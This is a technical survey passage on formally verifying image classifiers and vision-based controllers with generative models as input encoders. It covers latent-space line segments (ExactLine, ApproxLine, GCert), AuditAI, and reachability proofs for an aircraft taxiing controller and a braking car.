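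The attack columns favour classifiers trained with the same generator that produces the attacks. The "corrupted" and "new" columns are a fairer test, because the generator did not make those images. In these columns, classifiers trained on generated images score roughly 3 to 5 points higher than classifiers trained on the corruptions the generator learned from. A likely reason is that the generated images are more varied, since they also include mixtures, such as something between fog and blur.

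For the indoor scenes, the network labelled each pixel with its material. Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1 to 35.4 per cent, but lowered it under ordinary changes of lighting from 45.2 to 41.7 per cent. At the full radius, the attack images have dark shadows that hide parts of the scene, so some of the remaining errors may be on images that a person couldn't label either.

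Wong and Kolter obtained guarantees with randomised smoothing, which here classifies an image by a majority vote over many random codes. Each certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. With the strongest noise they tried (standard deviation 3.19), they certified 39.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. For the indoor scenes, they certified 12.4 per cent of pixels at a radius that covers half the lighting changes.

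The failure at 10.2 probably occurs because the random codes land too far from the centre. Wong and Kolter give their typical distance from the centre as 23, near the edge of the set. That is the distance for noise with a standard deviation of 1 in about 500 dimensions. With a standard deviation of 3.19, the distance is about 71, where the generator has not been trained.

### Learning without pairs

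Unpaired images, such as photographs of some signs in sunshine and of other signs in snow, are much easier to collect than pairs. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) learns a generator G(x, p) from such images. For a random sunny image x and a random parameter vector p, training minimises the distance between the distribution of G(x, p) and that of the snowy images.

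The generator comes from MUNIT, an existing system for translating images from one collection to another. MUNIT splits an image into a content code, which should hold the sign, and a second code for conditions such as weather. Changing the second code and decoding gives the same sign in different weather. MUNIT also trains networks to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. The parameter p has only two numbers for small images and eight for larger ones.

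Robey and colleagues train classifiers on the generated images in three ways: on random samples, on the worst of several random samples, or on the result of a gradient search. In one experiment, they trained a generator to add snow, using unlabelled images of traffic signs with no snow and with light snow. They then trained a classifier on labelled snow-free images and the worst of ten generated samples. On signs in the heaviest snow, it reached 70.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier trained on labelled images with no snow and with light snow. For haze, the figures were 70.1 and 47.5 per cent. Training with a generator that lowers brightness, learned on one set of traffic signs, raised accuracy on another set from 47.6 to 73.0 per cent. These figures are test accuracies and don't prove that the classifiers are robust.

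But without pairs, the data do not determine which snowy image belongs to which sunny one. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that a large enough network can match the target distribution while pairing input images with target images in any order. For example, if 3s and 8s are equally common, a generator meant to brighten dim digits can turn every 3 into a bright 8 and every 8 into a bright 3, and still match the distribution of bright digits perfectly.

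That paper's remedy is cycle consistency, which requires a second network to translate each output back to the original image. This rules out generators that turn many different images into the same one, but not the swap, because the second network can swap the digits back. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, analysed the exact solutions of this training problem and concluded that hidden symmetries of this kind can make the result useless. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) shows existing methods changing the identity of digits in translation and argues that a single alignment removes the ambiguity.

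A swapped digit is worse for verification than for training. The query requires the classifier to give every generated image the label of the original, so a classifier could pass only by mislabeling the swapped digit. The necessary subset property also can't be tested with unpaired data, because the test compares a generated image with a real changed image of the same scene, which unpaired data doesn't include. As a result, nobody can measure how much the set leaves out. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model isn't guaranteed to reflect natural conditions.

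### From a learned set to a verifier query

To turn a CVAE's perturbation set into a query, Wu and colleagues fix the image x and bound the code. The prior network has to run only once, because with x fixed its outputs μ(x) and σ(x) are constants. The expression μ(x) + σ(x)·u is then a linear layer in front of the generator, and the generator's image input is constant as well. The composed network is

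f(g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x)),

with u as its only free input. Unlike smoothing, verifying this network gives a guarantee without a probability attached, and the guarantee applies to the classifier itself.

Wu and colleagues use codes of eight numbers, compared with about 500 for Wong and Kolter. For digits, the generator has one hidden layer of 200 or 400 ReLUs and an output layer of sigmoids, which many verifiers can only approximate. A Euclidean ball of codes is not a polytope, so a verifier that accepts only linear constraints has to enclose it in a box. In eight dimensions, the corners of that box are 2.8 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

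A query of this form can also test a generator. In the competition benchmark that generates road scenes, the second network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from the generated image. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the verifier checks whether this estimate matches the distance given to the generator.

Wu and colleagues also used a CVAE to compare training methods on sheared digits. With a bound of 0.1 on the code, they certified 62.4 per cent of digits for an ordinary classifier and 86.6 per cent for one trained on generated images using the method Robey and colleagues propose. These certificates are for targeted robustness, which means no permitted code makes the classifier output one particular wrong class.

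A bound of 0.1 lets each of the code's eight numbers vary by a tenth of a prior standard deviation in either direction from the centre of the learned set. It does not mean a shear of up to 10 per cent. Every digit in the training pairs had a shear of at least 0.2, so the centre is probably a visibly slanted digit, and the proof covers small variations of that slant. The probability that a code drawn at random from the prior has all eight numbers within this bound is less than two in a billion.

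## Paths and directions in a generator's latent space

A ball of latent codes mixes all the changes that a generator has learned, so a proof about the ball is hard to put into words. A line segment can represent a single nameable change, such as a head turning from left to right. For the head turn, the segment joins e₁ and e₂, the codes of a photograph and its mirror image. The input encoder is g(e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁)), where g is the generator and α runs from 0 to 1. The head faces left at α = 0 and right at α = 1, and it usually appears at intermediate angles in between.

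A segment can also start at one image's code and follow a direction that represents an attribute, such as having a moustache. One common way to find this direction is to take the average code of faces with a moustache and subtract the average code of faces without one. Adding larger and larger multiples of this difference to a face's code gradually gives the face a moustache.

In both cases the composed network has only one free input, the position on the segment, so a verifier can often calculate the output exactly at every point.

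### Following a segment exactly

Along a line segment, a ReLU layer is linear except where the input to one of its ReLUs crosses zero, so it can bend the segment only at those points. A network of weighted sums and ReLUs therefore maps a line segment to a chain of line segments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents ExactLine, an algorithm that computes this chain layer by layer.

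Their example is a small network that takes a person's age a and income b, in thousands of dollars, and returns a loan-approval score and a premium:

score = ReLU(−1.7a + b + 3)

premium = ReLU(2a − 1.3b + 3)

Someone aged 20 earns 30 and expects their income to rise steadily to 50 at age 30. Along this segment, the input of the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2, crossing zero a third of the way along, and the input of the second falls from 4 to −2, crossing zero two thirds of the way along. The ReLUs output (0, 4) at the start, (0, 2) at the first crossing, (1, 0) at the second and (2, 0) at the end. Joining these four points in order with straight lines gives the outputs for every age from 20 to 30.

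A linear function on a straight piece is lowest at one of the ends, so a verifier can prove that score and premium always add up to at least 1 by checking only the four points, where the sums are 4, 2, 1 and 2.

A second ReLU layer would treat each of the three pieces separately. Each ReLU can cut a piece at most once, so a layer of d ReLUs turns one piece into at most d + 1, and l layers produce at most (d + 1)ˡ. Real networks produce far fewer pieces because most ReLUs never switch between active and inactive along the line. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces on lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the average ranged from 2,583 to 14,065 depending on the network. ExactLine often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

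They also used ExactLine on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, varying only the distance to an approaching aircraft. Within a range of distances where the network otherwise advises a weak left turn, ExactLine found a stretch where it advises a strong one. A plot made from sampled distances missed this stretch.

### ApproxLine

Generators produce longer chains than classifiers. According to *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, better generators produce more segments, and the whole chain can exceed a GPU's memory. The paper's verifier, ApproxLine, therefore keeps the long segments exact and replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes.

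Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine goes along every chain with more than 1,000 points and groups consecutive segments into a box. It stops adding to the box when it reaches a segment longer than a chosen percentile of the lengths, or when the box reaches its share of the points. It then skips a segment and starts the next box. Each box contains the segments it replaces, so the method is sound. ApproxLine passes the boxes through later layers as plain ranges. If memory still runs out, it starts again with settings that allow more boxes.

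Every segment and box has a weight, the share of the original path that it represents. In the paper's example, the path has become a chain with corners (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), whose four segments represent 20, 20, 20 and 40 per cent of the path. A ReLU layer sets the negative values to zero, which splits two segments and makes six in all. ApproxLine puts the first five in a box where the first coordinate ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5. The box represents 60 per cent of the path, and the remaining segment, from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), represents 40 per cent.

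Suppose the classifier is right whenever the second number is larger than the first. This holds everywhere in the box, which accounts for 60 per cent of the path. It also holds on the first 70 per cent of the remaining segment, up to (2.75, 2.75), which adds another 28 per cent of the path. The classifier is therefore right on exactly 88 per cent of the path. If the box had contained both correctly and incorrectly classified points, ApproxLine's bounds would have been 28 and 88 per cent, because the box does not record how the 60 per cent is divided between the two.

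For a yes-or-no answer, ApproxLine checks whether every segment and box lies entirely on the correct side. A segment that crosses to the wrong side is a real failure because segments are exact, but a box that crosses may be a false alarm.

The main experiments used CelebA, a data set of celebrity photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the network under test, which detects 40 attributes such as baldness, had 24,676. For 100 pairs of people with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the share of the path on which the detector's predictions stay the same. The lower and upper bounds were less than 0.2 percentage points apart on average and took under 30 seconds to compute.

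Exact propagation often ran out of memory on these networks, and random sampling often reached the 60-second limit before its estimate was as precise as ApproxLine's. A convex relaxation was the fastest method but proved nothing, because the convex hull of the path contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two faces. On handwritten digits, exact propagation finished but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine, and two tighter convex relaxations also proved nothing.

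On the path between one photograph and its mirror image, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay constant as the head turns. The other eight do change somewhere on the path. On a path that adds a moustache to a face, it proved that 30 attributes stay constant, including "bald" and "young". The detector classified "no beard" correctly on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of that path.

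Such a precise figure does not show which network caused the error. The detector may misclassify a moustache as a beard, or the generator may add a beard along with the moustache. The result tests the detector only if the generator is trusted, and vice versa. If neither is trusted, it measures how well the two agree.

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version called GenProve and lists age and hair colour among the changes that generators can make.

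### When the path strays

Interpolating between two codes may change attributes other than the intended one. Yuan and colleagues point out that a face may change gender as it turns, and that the path from an image to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may include one rotated by 90. Interpolation also needs both end images, which may not be available. For example, there may be no pair of photographs showing the same dog standing and lying down.

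*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) shows that this problem also affects StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic photographs. Images in the middle of straight paths through its latent space had unnatural warping, deformed textures or an unclear class. Curved paths chosen using the internal features of a robustly trained classifier gave smoother changes. A verifier could approximate such a curve with many short segments and process each one exactly, but this would require more runs.

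A failed proof is hard to interpret if the path strays from the intended change. For example, if a face changes gender halfway along the path, a gender classifier is correct to change its answer there, even though this makes the proof fail.

### Finding a direction for each attribute

Yuan and colleagues' GCert framework searches for latent directions that each change one attribute. It starts from the generator's Jacobian J at the image's latent code, a table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent number. A small latent step v changes the image by about Jv, whose squared size is vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

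In a generator with two latent numbers, z₁ and z₂, and two pixels that both equal z₁ + z₂, every entry of the Jacobian J is 1 and every entry of JᵀJ is 2. A step in the direction (1, 1) changes both pixels, but a step in the direction (1, −1) changes neither, because the changes in z₁ and z₂ cancel.

In a real generator, no direction has exactly zero effect. GCert therefore splits JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix, which holds the main effects, and a remainder that it treats as noise. A singular value decomposition of the low-rank matrix gives orthogonal directions. If the matrix has rank r, only the first r directions change the image noticeably.

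The directions with little effect are useful for local changes. To open a person's eyes, GCert computes one Jacobian for the pixels around the eyes and another for the rest of the image. It takes a direction that changes the eyes and projects it onto the directions that have little effect on the rest.

This procedure finds directions but does not label them, so a person still has to look at the images and decide what each direction changes. The Jacobian also describes the generator only near the starting code, so the same direction may change something else further along the segment.

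GCert also changes the generator's training so that images vary smoothly along a path. Each training step picks two random codes, z₀ and z₁, and a point z at a random fraction λ of the way between them. It adds the penalty

‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z)‖,

which is small when the image at z is close to the weighted average of the two end images. (The paper prints a minus sign before the second term, apparently a slip. At λ = 0 that version would push every pixel value towards zero.)

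A generator trained on this penalty alone would fade from one image to the other instead of turning the head. The original training objective counteracts this fading by favouring realistic images. Yuan and colleagues argue that if the directions are separate and the change is smooth, the segment contains every changed image and no others.

Each weather or artistic style needs its own generator, such as one that turns sunny scenes into rainy ones. GCert uses CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images, and adds an input for the strength of the effect, so the segment is a range of strengths.

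### From exponential to polynomial cost

Generators usually end in a sigmoid or tanh function, which keeps pixel values in range but is curved. GCert replaces this function with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which also stays between 0 and 1 but makes the whole composed network piecewise linear, allowing exact propagation.

Yuan and colleagues put the worst-case complexity of complete verification at (2ᴺ)ᴸ for a network with L layers of up to N neurons. With a segment as the input, and assuming that adding a generator doubles the number of layers, they put it at (N²)ᴸ. For three layers of 100 neurons, this reduces about 10⁹⁰ steps to 10¹². The complexity for a segment is polynomial in the width but still exponential in the depth. The reduction comes from the one-dimensional input, so it applies to any segment, whether or not its direction comes from GCert.

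The verifier ExactLine took one to four seconds per image to run a complete check of a digit classifier. A three-layer network's prediction stayed the same up to an average rotation of 41 degrees. For a deeper network trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits, the prediction stayed the same up to 90 degrees.

### Results for faces, weather and style

Yuan and colleagues then used GenProve to test a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They changed one photograph in each of 100 pairs from CelebA. The table gives bounds on the percentage of changed images for which the network's answer stays the same.

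| Change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Direction the head faces | 97.6 | 100 |
| Hair colour | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Nose size | 90.3 | 95.2 |
| Eyes opened, closed or given glasses | 60.3 | 69.7 |

Even at the upper bound for eyes, the network's answer changes for about 30 per cent of the altered images. If the generator changes nothing else, this is a real weakness, since closing the eyes doesn't change a person's identity.

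Yuan and colleagues tested weather effects on a network that predicts a steering angle from road images of 256 by 128 pixels. The strength of each effect runs from 0 to 1. They certified 97.5 per cent of 500 images for rain up to a strength of 0.2, 80.3 per cent up to 0.5 and 70.9 per cent up to 0.8. The figures for fog were 96.2, 75.2 and 61.7 per cent. The verifier was incomplete, so some of the failures may be due to loose bounds. They did not test rotations or shifts in this test, because moving the road also changes the correct steering angle.

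They also compared the kinds of change on a larger face-recognition network, a ResNet, keeping the average difference in pixel values equal. Artistic styles, weather filters and local changes such as closed eyes often altered the network's answer. Rotations and other geometric changes rarely did, even when large.

The available changes depend on the generator's training images. GCert found about 35 directions for faces at 256 by 256 pixels but only two to four for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32. The 256 by 256 face images were too large for the verifiers, so the certified results are for smaller face images.

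### Checking named attributes without generating images

AuditAI, the method in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, avoids the cost of verifying the generator. The classifier and the generator share a latent encoder, and the classifier computes its answer from the latent code. The verifier has to analyse only the layers after the code, so it never deals with pixels. (Hanspal and Lomuscio also reduce the work of reconstructing images, by adding an invertible encoding head to the network under test.)

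In AuditAI, an auditor chooses an attribute, such as pose, and lets its latent coordinate vary by up to ε in either direction while the others stay fixed. This is again a line segment, but AuditAI bounds the outputs over it with linear relaxation and intervals instead of computing them exactly. Besides the usual classifier and generator losses, training penalizes answers that the verifier cannot prove.

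The table shows the verified error, the percentage of test images for which the verifier could not rule out a mistake. One classifier detects glasses on faces and the other detects vegetation on towers.

| Classifier and attribute varied | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | ε = 2.0 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, pose | 1 | 20 | 37 | 48 | 53 |
| Glasses, expression | 1 | 13 | 29 | 58 | 56 |
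| Vegetation, clouds | 2 | 14 | 32 | 44 | 51 |
| Vegetation, brightness | 1 | 18 | 35 | 49 | 54 |

Each column uses a classifier trained for that value of ε, which is why the error for expression can fall slightly at the end.

AuditAI's developers tested how far the latent numbers can move before images stop looking real by showing people pairs of real and generated chest X-rays. Up to ε = 1.0, people picked out the generated image about half the time, as expected by chance. At ε = 4.0 and above, they were right more than 70 per cent of the time, so the developers advise against reporting verified accuracy for ranges that large.

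A proof about latent codes may not hold for photographs. When the developers changed brightness directly in the pixels, they counted 96 of 1,000 certified images as open to attack at ε = 0.5. They used an incomplete verifier, so the true number may be lower. They consider the result good, but it means that a certificate for the brightness attribute does not guarantee robustness to real changes in brightness.

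AuditAI also gives users a list of verified ranges, so they can encode a new image and check whether its pose is within the verified range. Each range combines the results for many training images. A new face also differs from those images in its other latent numbers, and none of the proofs covers its combination of numbers. The range is therefore only statistical evidence about new faces.

### Several changes at once

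If one proof covers a turning head and another covers a growing moustache, neither covers a turned head with a moustache. Two directions span a flat two-dimensional region, which no finite number of line segments can fill. Exact propagation would have to divide this region into polygons, which are harder to track than the pieces of a line.

Randomised smoothing can cover several directions at once, though only with a probabilistic guarantee. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) smooths over an ellipsoid in the latent space, which can extend further along some attributes than others. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies smoothing to classifiers that first predict human-readable concepts and then use these to choose a class. It certifies the classifiers against a ball of latent changes and, separately, against a limited number of wrong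 concepts.

### Robustness over everything a generator can produce

A segment starts from one image, so even a perfect result applies only to that image. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a definition that covers a generator's whole output. They train a generator G for each class c and draw a random code x. A classifier C is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class,

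P( C(G(x′)) = c for every x′ within ε of x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of random codes must have a neighbourhood of size 0.1 in which the classifier makes no mistake.

To check this, a program draws codes, runs a verifier on the neighbourhood of each one and counts the proofs. With 10,000 codes, this estimates the percentage to within about one point. A single check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes at the time, so even at 30 seconds each, 10,000 checks would have taken about three and a half days. Fijalkow and Gupta therefore measured a weaker property, global correctness, which only requires testing the classifier at the sampled codes.

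Fijalkow and Gupta tested eight digit classifiers that all scored above 99 per cent on the usual test set. On images from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, the classifiers scored between 92.8 and 97.7 per cent. The three trained on similarly altered digits did best. The generator may have caused some of the errors by producing bad images. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, four of the images were unreadable or looked like a different digit.

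They also searched for pairs of nearby codes whose images the classifier labels differently, and found some in under a minute. One search takes 16 steps and tries 10 random directions at each step. The resulting images look more like handwriting than the usual adversarial examples, which add noise to the pixels.

The definition depends on the generator, so Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators in the same way on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit. Both gave roughly the same scores. But the two sets came from the same collection, so this test cannot reveal kinds of handwriting that the collection lacks. If a generator never produces a crossed 7, a classifier can misread every crossed 7 without getting a worse score.

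## Encoding camera images for an aircraft taxiing controller

The proofs described so far concern a network's output for a single image. A controller that steers an aircraft acts on a stream of images, and each action affects the next image. Its safety property concerns the aircraft's position rather than pixel values, so an input encoder for this task has to map a position and a heading to the images the camera could take there.

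Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, learned such an encoder for a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. The aircraft's state has two numbers, its distance p from the centre line in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. A network estimates both from the image of a wing-mounted camera, and a fixed rule converts the estimates into a steering angle:

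φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centre line and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line, and that it ends up near the centre line.

### A conditional generator of runway images

To collect training data, Katz and colleagues placed the simulated aircraft in 10,000 random states along a 200-metre stretch of runway, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30 and 30 degrees. They took one image in each state, then cropped it, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels, the form the controller takes as input.

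The state does not fully determine the image. The centre line is dashed, so for the same p and θ the camera may show a dash or a gap, depending on how far along the runway the aircraft is. The generator therefore takes the state and two latent numbers, each between −1 and 1. The latent numbers are meant to capture such differences, but training does not assign either of them a particular meaning.

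Katz and colleagues trained the generator G as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN). A second network, the discriminator D, receives an image together with a state and estimates the probability that the image is real. The generator is trained to minimise the average of

log(1 − D(G(z, s), s))

over random latent codes z and states s, which rewards images that the discriminator takes for real ones. Because the discriminator also sees the state, a realistic picture of the wrong part of the runway does not fool it. But this loss never compares a generated image with a particular real one, so a generator can do well on it while leaving out some of the real images altogether.

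### Distillation into a ReLU network

The best generators of this type are convolutional, and most verifiers at the time required fully connected ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a smaller network, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, to replace the convolutional generator. Training a small network to imitate a large one is called distillation. For random codes and states, the training minimised the average of

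‖G_large(z, s) − G_small(z, s)‖₁ − λD(G_small(z, s), s),

with λ = 0.007. The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two networks' pixels, and the second rewards images that the discriminator accepts. Imitation is an easier task than the original one, because the large generator supplies a single correct image for every code and state.

For comparison, they also trained a network of the same size without imitation, as a generator competing against the discriminator from the first round.

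### Recall and mode collapse

Katz and colleagues ran a verifier on the small generator to find out how many real images the generator leaves out. For each training image, the verifier finds the closest generated image by Euclidean distance. Sampling random latent codes would give only an upper limit on this distance, and a large value might mean that the sampling had missed a good code. The verifier searches the whole latent range, so a large distance means that the generator cannot produce an image closer to the real one.

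Recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from white to black, or to each of the 128 pixels differing by about 0.09.

The distilled generator had much better recall than the one trained without imitation. Its worst match was an image near the edge of the state space, where the generated edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The other generator seemed to produce only views between dashes, and its worst match lacked large parts of a centre-line dash. This is mode collapse, a common failure in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real. If that generator had been used as the encoder, a controller that failed whenever a dash came into view could still have passed verification.

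The first verification runs revealed that the distilled generator often produced images with artefacts near the edge of the latent range. Katz and colleagues limited both latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removes 36 per cent of the codes. Narrowing the range makes the property easier to prove but could exclude realistic images, so they checked recall again and found no significant loss. The check used the training images, which show one stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

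### From steering bounds to reachable positions

Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells (128 by 128), each 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees. The composed network's four inputs are p, θ and the two latent numbers. For each cell, a verifier that combines linear relaxation with input splitting computed, to within 0.0001, the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all permitted pairs of latent numbers.

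The equations of motion turn these bounds into bounds on the next state. With speed v, time step Δt and a distance L of 5 metres between the front and back wheels, they are

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The extreme values of p, θ and φ give a rectangle that contains every possible next state. Each cell that the rectangle touches counts as a possible successor, so a finite graph of cells can represent the aircraft's motion.

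To check the first property, the program marks every cell beyond the runway's edge, then repeatedly marks every cell with a marked successor until nothing changes. The aircraft can never leave the runway from an unmarked cell. A marked cell is inconclusive, because the bounds may include successors that the aircraft cannot actually reach. The proof succeeded for every starting position on the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The inconclusive cells on the runway were near an edge, with the aircraft pointing away from the centre. Katz and colleagues think the aircraft probably has no time to turn back from these cells, in which case better bounds would not help.

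For the second property, the program followed the graph forwards from all states within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line. The set of reachable cells shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on.

The verifier lets the latent numbers take new values at every step, so a dash may appear and disappear in an order that no real runway would produce. These unrealistic sequences can make a proof fail, but they do not weaken a proof that succeeds.

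### Composition and unrolling

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found two sources of error in this method.

The first arises within a step. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line with a heading error between 4 and 4.5 degrees, and the network estimates its state perfectly. The steering angle is then between −1.98 and −1.76 degrees. The controller issues one command per second, and at this speed the heading changes by about the steering angle each second. An aircraft at 4 degrees ends up at 2.24, and one at 4.5 degrees at 2.52, so the range narrows from 0.5 to 0.28 degrees. The original method bounds the steering separately from the heading, so its bounds include 4.5 degrees with the weakest correction and 4 degrees with the strongest. The resulting range is 2.02 to 2.74 degrees, which is wider than the initial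 range.

Cai and colleagues remove most of this error through composition, analysing the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together. They first added the equations as an extra network layer, but the verifier's initial bounds on φ were so wide that the tangent became infinite. They then used an exact method that tracks how each steering angle depends on the state, and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error.

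The second error comes from rounding up to whole cells after every step. Unrolling reduces it by chaining two or more steps into one network and rounding only at the end. Each additional step adds a copy of the generator, a copy of the controller, and two latent inputs.

| Method | Cells reached from one cell in two steps | Cells in the final region | Time to converge | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
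| Original | 55 | 661 | 22 s | not given |
| Composition | 40 | 383 | 22 s | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 26 s | 3,955 hours |

The original method took 22 seconds to converge in this rerun, compared with the 16 seconds Katz and colleagues published. The final region shrinks by 64 per cent, but unrolling takes 77 times as much computing as composition alone. The tighter bounds matter most when there is little margin. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the unrolled version could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

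Rounding causes much larger errors in Cai and colleagues' second example, a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary vehicle. The cells measure 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres in one step. If it starts at the edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one, and after rounding it could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge. Rounding also raises its speed back to 0.3 metres per second. Because this repeats at each step, the verifier moves a car that has almost stopped across the full 60 metres and into the obstacle.

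Without unrolling, the method proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Unrolling two steps proved 384 safe, and three steps proved 2,669. Simulation found collisions from 3,463 cells, leaving 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller to five actions per second cut the undecided share from 39 to 3.5 per cent, because the car moves further between roundings. However, those proofs apply only to the slower controller, which is slightly less safe.

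Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since determined whether each cell is safe at the original 20 actions per second, using the same generator and 1,043 GPU-hours. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions from the other 3,464. Unrolling contributed only three of the proofs, and they do not yet know why. Most of the proofs, 3,774, combined forward and backward analysis. The backward analysis computes the states from which a collision is possible and shows that the car cannot be in any of them.

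### Fewer latent numbers, or latent numbers with a meaning

A range such as −0.8 to 0.8 for a latent number does not correspond to any particular set of runway conditions. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that latent numbers also enlarge the image set well beyond what the camera produces. Their generator has no latent numbers, so it produces a single image for each state. On a braking task and three simple control problems, a conditional GAN gave bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times wider than their generator did.

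A generator without latent numbers works if the state determines everything in the image that the controller responds to. On the taxiing runway, however, such a generator could produce only a dash or only a gap for a given state, so it would miss every image of the other kind. Geng and colleagues also add a term to the generator's training loss so that the controller acts on generated images as it does on real ones. If this term has too much weight, the generator fits that controller rather than the camera.

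Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent numbers but give each one a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking task, the only latent number is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. Because they record it with every training image, they can train the generator by comparing its output directly with the real image, without a discriminator. The state alone determines the image's geometry, and the sun's height only rescales and shifts its brightness and colours. With this generator, they have so far proved 4,677 of the 10,000 cells safe and found collisions starting from another 3,498.

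They also returned to the taxiing images, where one of their generators, with 50,000 parameters, had a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.037 on 1,002 test images. Katz and colleagues' distilled generator, which has 232,000 parameters and was trained on those images, had an error of 0.041. This doesn't show that the new generator has better recall, because the test fixes the GAN's latent numbers at the middle of their range, whereas recall is measured using the best code for each image. A generator that always produced a blurred average of dash and gap could have a low pixel error in this test but poor recall.

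### Exact models of the sensor

A designer who knows the geometry of the scene can write the encoder by hand instead of learning it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) wrote one for a robot with a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in a fixed set of directions. While a beam hits the same flat wall, its length is a linear function of the robot's position. For example, if a beam meets a wall at 60 degrees to the perpendicular, moving one metre straight towards the wall shortens the beam by two metres. Sun and colleagues divide the floor plan into regions where each beam keeps hitting the same wall, so the encoder is exactly linear in each region. The method requires the robot to keep a fixed heading, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of beams and obstacle corners.

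The road scene in Yang and Rinard (2019), *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, is closer to the taxiing problem. A camera looks along a straight road with three painted lines, and a network estimates the camera's sideways offset and angle from a 32-by-32-pixel image. About ten constants describe the whole scene, including the road's width, the camera's height and the brightness of each surface. Each pixel's value is the brightness of the point where a ray through that pixel hits the road or the sky.

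Yang and Rinard divide the offsets and angles into tiles, enclose each tile's images in a box of pixel ranges, and bound the network's estimates over that box. If the true offset in a tile is between 10 and 10.5 and the estimate is between 9.8 and 10.9, the error is at most 0.9. They prove good accuracy for the vast majority of tiles. The result bounds the error of a single estimate, so showing that the car stays on the road would require further analysis of its motion.

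A camera is harder to write as a ReLU network than a laser scanner because perspective requires division. An object twice as far away looks half as big. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) avoids the division by changing coordinates. It describes a landing aircraft by where the ends of the runway's edge lines appear in the image, instead of by its altitude and distance. A pixel is white if the line between two such points crosses one of the pixel's four sides, which ReLUs can test exactly. The camera's fixed parameters determine the network's weights, so no training is involved. The runway's dimensions are used only in the change of coordinates.

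The test uses 68 ReLUs per pixel for each edge line, or 17,408 per line for a 16 by 16 image. Verifying a small landing controller took an average of 76 seconds for each of 4,096 regions. The images contain only two white lines on black, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry name the lack of noise as a limitation.

A later method by Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, allows for some difference between real and modelled images. It models any flat object made of polygons, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, and uses the model to train networks that estimate the camera's position with a guaranteed bound on the error. The guarantee holds if the object is fully visible, clearly different positions never give the same image, and the real black-and-white image differs from the modelled one by no more than a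 set number of pixels. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) also works back from an image to a position, including for a landing aircraft. It computes a set containing every image possible from each range of positions, then rules out the ranges whose sets cannot match the observed image.

### Rendering a reconstructed scene

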